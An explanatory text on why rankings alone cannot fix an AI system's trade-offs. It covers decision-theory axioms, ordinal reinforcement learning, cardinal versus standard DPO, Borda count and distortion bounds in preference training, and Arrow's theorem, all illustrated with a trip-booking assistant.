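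However, the designer cannot build the common scale from two separate rankings alone. In an example adapted from Fargier and Perny, an on-time arrival (implausibility grade 0) is more plausible than a delay (grade 0.5). Booking F gives the best of four packages if the arrival is on time and the worst if it is delayed. Booking G gives the second-best if the arrival is on time and the third-best if it is delayed.

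| Grades for the four packages | F's lowest grade | G's lowest grade | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | F |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | G |

The packages and the situations are in the same order in both rows, but the choice changes because the delay in the first row is too implausible for its results to matter.

*Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin, 1998) gives axioms for a broader family of these rules, which use a kind of median instead of the average used in expected utility. *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty* (Dubois and Fargier) notes that qualitative rules can also fail to distinguish between options because the value scale is too coarse.

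### Dominance, worst cases and quantiles

If the assistant knows the probabilities, it can compare whole lotteries using only the ranking of packages. Consider three bookings:

| Booking | Chance of best | Chance of middle | Chance of worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Early standby | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Late standby | 45% | 0% | 55% |

One option first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every package, it has at least as high a chance of delivering that package or a better one. Early standby has a 60 per cent chance of delivering the best package, and late standby has a 45 per cent chance. Their chances of delivering at least the middle package are also 60 and 45 per cent, so early standby dominates late standby.

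Everyone who shares the ranking and goes by average utility will accept this comparison. With three packages, the average utility of a lottery is

u(worst) + P(middle or better) × [u(middle) − u(worst)] + P(best) × [u(best) − u(middle)].

Both differences in brackets are positive, so raising either probability raises the average. But dominance can't compare the fixed booking with early standby, because the fixed booking has the higher chance of at least the middle package, while early standby has the higher chance of the best one. The sizes of the differences would settle the question, but dominance doesn't use them. Weng finds that dominance rules out too few policies to guide an agent.

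The worst-case rule picks the option whose worst possible result is best, so it picks the fixed booking. It ignores probabilities, and would make the same choice even if early standby had a 99.9 per cent chance of the best package.

A quantile rule compares lotteries by their results at a chosen point, such as the median. To find the median, the assistant orders the possible results from worst to best and takes the one at which the cumulative probability reaches half. The median is the best package for early standby, the middle one for the fixed booking and the worst one for late standby. The rule therefore ranks early standby first, however bad the other 40 per cent of cases are. It ranks late standby last, although its chance of the best package is only 15 percentage points lower than early standby's.

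The designer can make the rule more cautious by choosing a lower quantile. At the 5 per cent quantile, the assistant compares the result that each option meets or exceeds at least 95 per cent of the time, so it picks the fixed booking. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes that web companies often judge performance by the minimum quality that 99 per cent of outcomes reach. The paper applies the rule to rankings of whole episodes, so the designer does not have to score individual steps. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a method that also needs only a ranking of results, and suggests that averages may be the wrong criterion for a decision made only once.

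### How quantiles can reverse a plan

In *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng (2012) studies quantiles in Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The agent knows the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Weng counts how often a policy earns each reward, giving less weight to later ones, and takes a quantile of the resulting distribution.

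One of Weng's examples shows how this can make an agent change its plans. Suppose a booking site offers two plans. Plan A has a 52 per cent chance of the best package and a 48 per cent chance of the worst. Plan B has a 62 per cent chance of the middle package and a 38 per cent chance of the worst. The assistant prefers A because its median outcome is the best package, while B's is the middle one.

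Now suppose the site is down half the time. The assistant then has to use an agency that offers a 40 per cent chance of the middle package and a 60 per cent chance of the worst. Before it knows whether the site is working, the overall chances are:

| Intended plan | Best | Middle | Worst | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A if the site works | 26% | 20% | 54% | Worst |
| B if the site works | 0% | 51% | 49% | Middle |

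The assistant will plan to choose B, then prefer A once the site loads, although the traveller's preferences haven't changed. Dynamic programming doesn't work here because it requires the best choice in a situation to be the same whatever came before. Weng proves that a best policy still exists for any given starting situation, and finds it by linear programming.

### Comparing options with a benchmark

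Weng's earlier paper scores each policy against a fixed benchmark lottery. In the simplest version, the score is the chance that the policy's result is at least as good as one drawn separately from the benchmark. Each policy gets a single score, so the resulting preferences can't form a cycle.

Suppose the benchmark has a 20 per cent chance of the best package, 60 per cent of the middle one and 20 per cent of the worst. The best package always matches or beats the benchmark, the middle one does so 80 per cent of the time and the worst one 20 per cent. The fixed booking scores 0.80 and early standby scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the benchmark has a 60 per cent chance of the best package and 20 per cent of each of the others, the fixed booking's score falls to 0.40, while early standby's stays at 0.68.

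Picking a benchmark is therefore a way of choosing utilities. Weng acknowledges that designers who no longer have to set rewards still have the difficult task of picking a benchmark, but they may find a benchmark easier to justify, for example by using the results of an existing policy. A designer who numbers the rewards 1, 2, 3 and so on has implicitly picked a benchmark in which every level is equally likely.

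In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) use the other available actions as the benchmark. Their agent learns how often each action leads to each level of reward, then scores the action by its average chance of beating the others, counting a tie as half a win. On several standard test problems, it performed about as well as agents that learned from numerical rewards, and early evidence suggests it does better than they do when nobody has carefully tuned the rewards.

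The weakness of this method is that an irrelevant option can change the choice. Early standby beats the fixed booking 60 per cent of the time, so early standby scores 0.6 and the fixed booking scores 0.4. Suppose we add a booking that always delivers a package ranked between the middle and worst packages. The fixed booking always beats it, and early standby beats it 60 per cent of the time. The fixed booking's average rises to 0.7 while early standby's stays at 0.6, so the agent switches to the fixed booking because of an option it would never choose.

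### Asking the traveller to rank lotteries

The standard solution is to have the person rank lotteries as well as outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the ranking to satisfy four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two are:

- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
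- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B exactly when a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explains independence as the principle that replacing a gamble's prize with one that is at least as good can't make the gamble worse.

Scoring options against a fixed benchmark satisfies all four axioms, because it gives each package a number and averages those numbers. Most of the other rules above violate at least one axiom. Picking the option more likely to turn out better violates transitivity, and dominance violates completeness. The worst-case rule violates continuity, because it ranks a gamble with any chance of the worst package below the middle package. The median rule violates independence, because adding the same chance of using the agency to plans A and B reversed their order.

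If a ranking satisfies all four axioms, each outcome has a utility, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. To find these utilities, the assistant can set the best package at 1 and the worst at 0, then ask whether the traveller would prefer the middle package for certain or a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of the best package and a 50 per cent chance of the worst. If they choose the middle package, the assistant raises the chance of the best to 75 per cent. If they then choose the gamble, it tries 62.5 per cent, and so on. Seven questions narrow the middle package's utility to a range of less than one percentage point. With eight packages, six lie between the best and the worst, so the assistant needs 42 questions.

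Suppose the traveller is indifferent at 65 per cent. The middle package then has a utility of 0.65, so the fixed booking beats early standby, which is worth 0.60. If the chance of getting the best package on standby rose to 70 per cent, the assistant should switch to standby.

The axioms also justify averaging utilities in more complicated lotteries. Suppose a booking has a 30 per cent chance of the best package, 50 per cent of the middle one and 20 per cent of the worst. Independence lets us replace the middle package with the gamble that the traveller finds equally good. The booking then gives the best package with probability 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.65 = 0.625, and the worst one otherwise. We can convert every lottery in this way and pick the one with the highest chance of the best package. That chance is the lottery's average utility. The argument assumes that the traveller cares only about the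 total chances, not about how many stages the lottery has.

These utilities combine the traveller's feelings about the packages with their attitude to risk. A traveller may be indifferent at 65 per cent because the middle package is fairly close to the best, or because they dislike gambling. The assistant can use the utilities to choose among lotteries whichever reason applies. If the prizes are whole histories, turning the utilities into a Markov reward function also requires temporal γ-indifference.

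### The Allais pattern

The most famous objection concerns independence. In the 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of choices in which many people violate it. In one version, the riskier options have a higher prize but a slightly lower chance of winning:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $24,000 for certain | 33/34 chance of $27,000 |
| Second choice | 34% chance of $24,000 | 33% chance of $27,000 |

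Many people prefer a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33 per cent chance of $27,000 to a 34 per cent chance of $24,000. The second choice is the same as a 34 per cent chance of facing the first, because 34 per cent of 33/34 is 33 per cent. No utility for $24,000 is consistent with both preferences. If $27,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that the utility of $24,000 is above 33/34. The second implies that 0.34 times this utility is less than 0.33, so the utility must be below 33/34.

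Disliking risk does not by itself violate the axioms. The riskier option in the first choice averages about $26,200, but someone can consistently prefer a certain $24,000 if extra dollars matter less to them as they get richer. The violation comes from treating the same trade-off differently when one option is certain.

Allais intended this as an objection to expected utility as a theory of rational choice, not just of actual behaviour. One reply is that the choices are a mistake, which people should correct once they see how the two problems are related. Savage made such choices himself, then changed one after analysing the problem.

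Another reply is that the outcomes are not fully described. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $24,000 may feel worse than losing an ordinary gamble, so the two outcomes should have different utilities. This can make the choices consistent, but a theory that allows any such redescription rules out very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility, all of which have led to rival theories.

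A designer can check whether the problem affects a particular traveller. A traveller who values the middle package at 0.65 should be indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of it and a 32.5 per cent chance of the best package, with the worst package otherwise in both cases. If the traveller is instead indifferent when the chance of the best package is 28 per cent, the middle package's utility comes out at 0.56, which would make early standby better than the fixed booking. The assistant should then point out the conflict and ask the traveller to choose directly between the two bookings.

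## Choosing one policy for many situations

The trip-booking assistant may have to either always buy refundable tickets, which suits work trips, or never buy them, which suits holidays. Suppose the traveller's next ten trips are three work trips and seven holidays, and a refundable ticket gains the traveller $90 on each work trip and loses them $15 on each holiday. Always buying refundable tickets is then worth 3 × 90 − 7 × 15 = $165. If the gain is only $20 per work trip, the same policy loses $45. The traveller ranks the two tickets the same way on each trip in both cases, so these rankings don't show which policy is better.

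The difficulty disappears if the assistant can use a separate rule for each kind of trip. But travellers don't always mention why they are travelling, and an agent can't learn a separate rule for every situation. A language model answers many kinds of prompts with one set of parameters, so training that improves its answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum looked for such trade-offs by following 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of these increases may reflect imperfect learning rather than a real conflict between prompts.

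### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and model 2 answers the second better. Two developers would agree on both comparisons, but one prefers model 1 overall because she cares more about the first prompt, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2.

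The two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so they produce the same data. An algorithm that uses only this data can't distinguish between them, so any model it outputs is wrong for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

In their illustration, model A removes a dangerous error from a piece of medical advice, an improvement worth 100. Model B improves the spelling and style of two other answers, which is worth 0.2 per answer. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 overall.

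The theorem concerns a single developer's preferences, so the problem remains even if people never disagree. The problem does depend on the available models forcing a trade-off, because if one of them gives the best answer to every prompt, comparisons are enough to identify it. Comparing whole models would also avoid the problem, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

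They also work out what information is missing. Two reward functions r and r′ express the same preferences over models exactly when

r′(prompt, answer) = a × r(prompt, answer) + b(prompt),

where a is a positive number that is the same for every prompt, while b can differ from prompt to prompt. The designer therefore doesn't have to know whether a good booking for a work trip is better than a good booking for a holiday. They only need to measure the improvements on both trips in the same unit.

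### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum used money as the unit. Their labellers picked the better of two answers and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Training then adjusts the rewards to make

(reward of better answer − reward of worse answer − stated amount)²

as small as possible on average. Whitfill and Slocum call the version without a separate reward model cardinal DPO, or CDPO. They prove that their method finds the best available model if it has accurate amounts for every pair of answers to every prompt.

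Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, made more than 25,000 judgements in total. Some judgements measured value relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. One labeller valued getting a proper list of dataructures instead of an answer containing only a spreadsheet error message at 6.34. A slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13. On a small set of shared questions, the labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

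In the first of three experiments, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge the individual answers and then choose between the models as a whole. DPO and CDPO each used the judgements of individual answers to decide how much weight to give each model. CDPO gave more weight to a model the labeller considered at least as good as the other in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO was right 91.7 per cent of the time and DPO 33.3 per cent. Either choice counted as right when the labeller had no preference, so these figures add up to more than 100 per cent. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one because its results looked promising, which may have exaggerated CDPO's advantage.

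The second experiment replaced the labellers with an existing reward model. CDPO learned from the differences between the model's scores, while DPO learned only which score was higher. CDPO achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The score differences contained no errors, so the experiment shows how useful exact magnitudes would be but doesn't test people's estimates of them.

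The third experiment trained language models on the labellers' real judgements. The table shows how often each model favoured the answer people preferred, and how often it beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer, all comparisons equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred answer, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
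| Preferred answer, differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred answer, differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods were right about equally often overall, but CDPO did better on the comparisons that mattered more to the labellers. It did so partly by doing worse on style, which is the kind of trade-off it should make. The Arena-Hard difference is only 2.1 percentage points, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance test for it. CDPO's lead on the weighted measure grew from about 4 points to 28 when training used a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. The two methods scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

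### What the amounts assume

The labellers never had to pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. The best policy doesn't change if people overstate every amount by the same factor, but it can change if they exaggerate some kinds of improvement more than others. In the ticket example, a traveller who gains only $20 from a refundable ticket on a work trip might say it is worth $60, because being prepared sounds sensible. The assistant would then always buy refundable tickets, although this loses the traveller money overall.

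The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so an improvement worth $50 is exactly as good as five improvements worth $10 each. This is reasonable when the amounts are small compared with what the person can spend. It fails for a traveller with $500 left who would lose a $5,000 holiday without a visa. They can offer at most $500 for a reminder to apply, so the amount they state understates the reminder's importance.

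A dollar can also matter less to one labeller than to another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which removes differences in scale. This assumes that all labellers have equally strong preferences overall, which the data can't confirm.

Simpler labels leave more for the designer to decide. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains on graded preferences and by default spaces the grades equally, so a preference of grade 3 counts three times as much as one of grade 1. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. These judgements determine whether a gain on one work trip outweighs a loss on one holiday, but not whether it outweighs losses on two holidays.

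### Borda count

Most training data contain no amounts, so the training method determines the trade-offs in some other way. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that standard reward learning ranks options by their Borda count when people's answers depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as the purpose of a trip.

A Borda count gives an option one point for every option below it in a ranking, then adds up its points across rankings. With three options, the best gets 2 points, the middle one gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Dividing an option's total by the number of comparisons gives its average win rate, which was higher for the beach than for the city before the second mountain holiday was added. The theorem assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores. *Distortion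 of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that RLHF increasingly concentrates on the option with the highest Borda count as the penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens. By contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting rewards to numerical utilities by least squares recovers each option's average utility.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example in which the two differ. In a version with plane tickets, the assistant can't tell in advance whether the traveller's plans will change, so it must always buy the same kind of ticket. The changeable ticket costs a little more than the cheapest one and lets the traveller move the flight for a fee.

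| | Cheapest ticket | Changeable ticket | Fully refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on trip 1 (plans hold) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility on trip 2 (plans hold) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility on trip 3 (plans change) | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| **Total utility** | **2** | **2.5** | **1** |
| **Borda points** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The changeable ticket is the best policy, although it isn't the best choice on any single trip. The cheapest ticket gets more Borda points and beats the changeable one on two of the three trips, so choosing by Borda count or by majority vote would lead to the wrong policy.

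No other way of combining the rankings can solve this. If the changeable ticket were worth only 0.2 on each trip, its total would fall to 0.6 and buying the cheapest ticket would be the best policy, but every ranking would stay the same.

Borda count can also make the opposite mistake and pick an all-round option that is worthless. Suppose three trips rank four options as follows:

- A, D, B, C;
- B, D, C, A;
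- C, D, A, B.

D gets 6 points and each of the others gets 4. But if only the top option on each trip has any value, D is worth nothing on any of them.

Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to call two answers equally good unless one is significantly better. If differences below 0.2 count as ties, the cheapest ticket and the changeable ticket tie on each of the first two trips and both get 1.5 points per trip. The changeable ticket then wins by 4 points to 3. But the labellers have to know which differences are small enough to ignore, and Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only for a narrow set of tasks, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails.

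### Distortion

Distortion measures how much a method can lose by seeing only rankings. It is the largest possible value of

average utility of the best option / average utility of the option the method picks,

over all utilities that fit the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. Researchers usually assume that the utilities of all the options add up to 1 for each voter, or here for each trip. This rules out the case where one trip matters far more than the others, but the loss can still be large.

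Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with two options in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*. In the assistant's case, suppose policy A ranks higher for half of the trips and policy B for the other half, so the rankings give no reason to choose either. If the assistant picks A, the two policies may be worth 0.5 each on the trips where A ranks higher, while B is worth 1 and A 0 on the others. A then averages 0.25 and B 0.75, a ratio of 3. Tossing a coin between them would average 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 1.5. The ratio would also be no higher than 1.5 if the utilities favoured A instead, so randomising protects the assistant against the worst case.

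Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, show how to calculate the best random mix for any set of rankings. They prove that the worst case is always one in which each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero, so linear programming can find the best mix.

For the three plane tickets, always buying the cheapest one has a distortion of 2.5, reached when all tickets are equally good on the first two trips and only the refundable one is any use on the third. Always buying the changeable ticket has unbounded distortion, because it is never ranked first and could be worth nothing. The best mix buys the cheapest ticket with probability 8/15, the refundable one with probability 5/15 and the changeable one with probability 2/15, which limits the distortion to 5/3. This method gives the lowest probability to the ticket that was the best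 policy in the table. It makes sense as protection against unknown utilities, but it can't identify a good all-round option from the rankings.

### How the loss grows with the number of strategies

Zhao and colleagues apply the concept of distortion to language model training. They assume that a model has already learned a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, and that further training only teaches it which strategy to use for each prompt. They treat the prompts as voters and the strategies as candidates.

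They prove that for any such model and any training method, some objective leads to a large loss. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the best achievable average utility can exceed the trained model's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. The result applies when there are many more prompts than strategies or distinctions the model can draw between prompts.

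A simplified version of the argument shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an assistant has 100 strategies and can't tell its trips apart. The trips fall into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 ranks first for trips in group 1, strategy 2 for trips in group 2, and so on up to group 10. Whatever the training method, the assistant must use at least one of these ten strategies, say strategy 7, no more than 10 per cent of the time.

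Now suppose that strategy 7 is worth 1 on the trips in group 7 and every other strategy is worth nothing there. On all other trips, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that produce the rankings. Always using strategy 7 averages

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The trained assistant averages at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019,

so it falls short by a factor of about 5.7. The rankings don't reveal which group has the most at stake, so the training method can't know that it should have favoured strategy 7.

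The table repeats the calculation with 4 and 10,000 strategies, using as many groups as the square root.

| Strategies | Square root | Loss factor in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50.7 |

The theorem gives the rate of growth but not the constant that multiplies it, which is a little over one half for the larger numbers here. Real models can distinguish many prompts, so the full proof also has to show that this doesn't help enough. It does this by spreading the groups so evenly that, however the model distinguishes prompts, each set it treats alike contains a similar mix of groups.

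### When noisy answers help

If people's mistakes follow the usual Bradley-Terry formula, the information they carry about strength of preference can prevent the loss from growing with the number of options. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, study utilities between 0 and 1 and a number β that measures how reliable the answers are. They prove that with very many voters, the distortion of Borda count is at most

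β × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

When β is 5, voters pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. The limit is then about 5.1, whether there are four options or 10,000, and it rises to about 10 when β is 10. The guarantee gets weaker as the answers become more reliable, because even small differences in utility then produce almost unanimous choices.

Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on the exact form of the noise. In another version of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing one option over another is the first option's utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. Suppose two tickets are worth 0.9 and 0.3 on one trip, and 0.09 and 0.03 on another. Under this version, the traveller picks the better ticket 75 per cent of the time on both trips, although the improvement is ten times as large on the first. The usual formula, with β at 1,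 gives 65 per cent on the first trip and 51 per cent on the second.

With this ratio version, we can't tell from the choice rates which trips matter more. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of strategies, not just its square root. The loss is worse than in the noiseless case because they no longer assume that the utilities add up to the same total for every prompt.

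### Backtracking in language models

Zhao and colleagues think that standard preference training has this problem with backtracking, in which a language model stops to check or revise its reasoning. Backtracking is often unnecessary, but it can correct an answer that would otherwise be wrong. In answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to a small set of problems, they found that the great majority of backtracking served no purpose. They argue that the model can't tell when it needs to check, so it learns to check often. Like buying a changeable ticket, checking often is a good general policy that usually looks wasteful in any particular case.

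The researchers tested how a labeller would judge backtracking on 50 mathematics questions and 50 questions from a broader benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers looked for two correct ones, a direct answer and one with backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the labeller. With detailed instructions modelled on those used for RLHF, it chose the direct answer 78 per cent of the time in mathematics. On the other questions, it chose the direct answer 52 per cent of the time and the one with backtracking 41 per cent of the time. With a short instruction to pick the better answer, it chose the direct answer 94 per cent of the time in mathematics and 70 per cent of the time on the other questions.

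The backtracking answers in this test were long. When the researchers used the shortest correct answer of each kind, the direct answer still won between 56 and 78 per cent of the time.

This shows a bias in the labels but not its effect on a trained model, because the researchers didn't train a new model on them. Both answers were always correct, so the test left out cases where backtracking determines whether the answer is right. A real dataset would include some of those cases, and they would favour backtracking. The labeller was also a language model rather than a person. Developers who know that backtracking is useful can tell labellers not to penalise it, but this doesn't help with useful strategies that nobody has identified.

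### Adding a few numerical answers

A designer can avoid most of the loss without asking for the value of every option. In *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019) start with each voter's complete ranking, then ask how much the voter values particular options. They prove that with m options, about (log m)² questions per voter are enough to keep the distortion below a constant.

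Suppose a traveller has ranked eight policies for a trip and values the best at $80. The assistant looks for the last policy in the ranking worth at least half as much, or $40. It asks about the fourth policy (worth $50), then the sixth ($30), and then the fifth ($45). It can treat the second to fifth policies as worth $45 each, since their values lie between $45 and $80. It then repeats the search with thresholds of $20, $10 and so on. Each estimate is at least half the policy's true value, except for policies worth so little that the assistant can ignore them. Each search takes about log m questions and there are about log m thresholds, which is why the logarithm is squared.

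Zhao and colleagues recommend this as perhaps the most promising remedy for language models. They treat each prompt as a voter, so the questions have to be asked for every prompt, not just once for the whole dataset. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, (log m)² is 4 for four strategies, about 44 for 100 and about 177 for 10,000. The method therefore saves no work with four strategies, about half with 100 and almost all with 10,000.

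Amanatidis and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds, with a larger constant, if every answer is within a fixed factor of the truth. Voters can also answer questions such as "Is this at least twice as good as that?" instead of giving a value, provided each voter's utilities add up to 1. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) looks for methods that benefit from accurate numbers while keeping most of their worst-case guarantee when the numbers are wrong.

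Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) prove in *Beyond the worst case* that any deterministic method needs at least about log m questions per voter to keep the worst-case distortion constant.

### Worst cases and ordinary training

The square-root theorem shows that no training method is safe for every possible objective. It doesn't show that a typical objective causes a large loss, and nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real language model, so the table above can't predict how much a particular model will lose.

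Caragiannis and Fehrs study average results when each voter's value for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, even an assistant that picks at random gets at least half of the best achievable total. But if almost every value is 0 and a few are 1, no method that uses only rankings does much better than picking at random, and the loss can grow in proportion to the number of options. Rankings are therefore least reliable when something important is at stake only rarely, as with the medical error in Whitfill and Slocum's example. In this all-or-nothing case, asking each voter one numerical question keeps the average loss below a constant.

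Ebadian and colleagues point out that real rankings often lack the structure that produces the worst cases. They also calculate exact limits for several common voting methods with up to five options, and find them much better than the general formulas suggest. A developer can use their algorithm to calculate a chosen policy's distortion on the developer's own rankings.

Suppose the cheapest of three tickets is the best choice on 95 of 100 trips. If the utilities on each trip add up to 1, always buying the cheapest ticket has a distortion of at most 1.16, so the traveller gets at least 86 per cent of the total utility that the best single kind of ticket would provide. Asking the traveller more numerical questions would improve this result little. But the guarantee depends on every trip having the same total utility. If one of the other five trips is to a wedding, and the traveller would miss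 it without a changeable ticket, the assistant still has to find out how much that trip matters.

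## Combining rankings from many people

When one policy has to cover a traveller's work trips and holidays, rankings don't show which trips matter more. A policy that serves many people has the same problem. Suppose the trip-booking assistant must book the same package for all 100 employees of a company. Sixty slightly prefer package A and forty strongly prefer package B:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
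|---|---|---|
| 60 employees | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 employees | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Average of all 100** | **0.40** | **0.66** |

Option A beats option B by 60 votes to 40, but B's average utility is 65 per cent higher. These averages are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale. Rankings can't establish a common scale, so researchers have to assume one.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard reward learning treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared opinion. If 60 out of 100 employees firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer the alternative, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons in the training data. The result would be the same if one hesitant person picked A 60 times out of 100. Many developers also replace the individual answers with the majority's answer before training, which makes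 a 60–40 split look unanimous.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

With three or more options, a majority may not even produce a ranking. Suppose three travellers who must share a package rank the options as follows:

- Ana: A, B, C;
- Ben: B, C, A;
- Cleo: C, A, B.

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each traveller is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A reward model would give all three packages the same score, as it would with one person's cyclic answers.

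The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule avoids all such difficulties. His theorem concerns rules that turn any combination of complete, transitive individual rankings into a complete, transitive group ranking. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule can meet all these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
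- The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting meets the three conditions but can produce cycles. Borda count always produces a ranking but breaks the second condition. Suppose three travellers rank the packages A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the two travellers move C to last place, A wins with 8 points to B's 7, even though each traveller still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

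*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that guarantees in this tradition usually concern the worst case and don't account for which preferences are common in real data. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule fails for some combination of rankings, but not how often. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that add up comparable utilities, because these use information that rankings don't contain.

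Reward models can violate even the first condition, which Borda count always satisfies, because a real reward model has to score every answer with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. The weights that best fit the other comparisons may be wrong for that pair.

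### How noisy answers reveal strength

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a method can lose when people disagree. Each person in their model has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and compares options according to a Bradley-Terry model that multiplies the gap between the two options' utilities by β. Here β, which is the same for everyone, again measures how reliable people's answers are. If people pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99 per cent of comparisons, β is ln(99), or about 4.6.

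With this β, the sixty employees pick A only 61 per cent of the time, because they hardly care, while the forty pick B 98 per cent of the time. A therefore wins 38 per cent of all comparisons, and the pooled answers correctly favour B. For A to win, the sixty have to be much more decisive, which happens when β is above about 16.

This doesn't always work, because the Bradley-Terry formula is nonlinear. Suppose 187 of 1,000 travellers need a step-free hotel and get a utility of 1 from it and 0 from an ordinary hotel. The other 813 get 0.1 from the ordinary hotel and 0 from the step-free one because it is a long way out. Each hotel wins half of the comparisons, even though the average utility is 0.187 for the step-free hotel and 0.081 for the ordinary one.

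The 187 have a gap ten times as large as the others, but their answers are less than ten times as lopsided. A gap of 0.1 moves the choice rate 11 percentage points away from 50%, and a gap of 1 moves it 49 points. If the formula were linear, the second figure would be ten times the first, and the hotel with the higher win rate would also have the higher average utility.

### The loss no method can avoid

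If we add 98 more ordinary hotels that are just as good as the first, every hotel wins half of its comparisons against every other. When each traveller answers only one question, no method can tell which of the 100 hotels is the step-free one. Any method has to guess, and will nearly always pick a hotel with less than half the step-free hotel's average utility.

Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that, with one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

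(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For large β, the formula is close to β/2. It gives 2.34 when people are 99 per cent certain about the largest possible gap, and 3.46 when they are 99.9 per cent certain. More data of the same kind can't reduce this loss.

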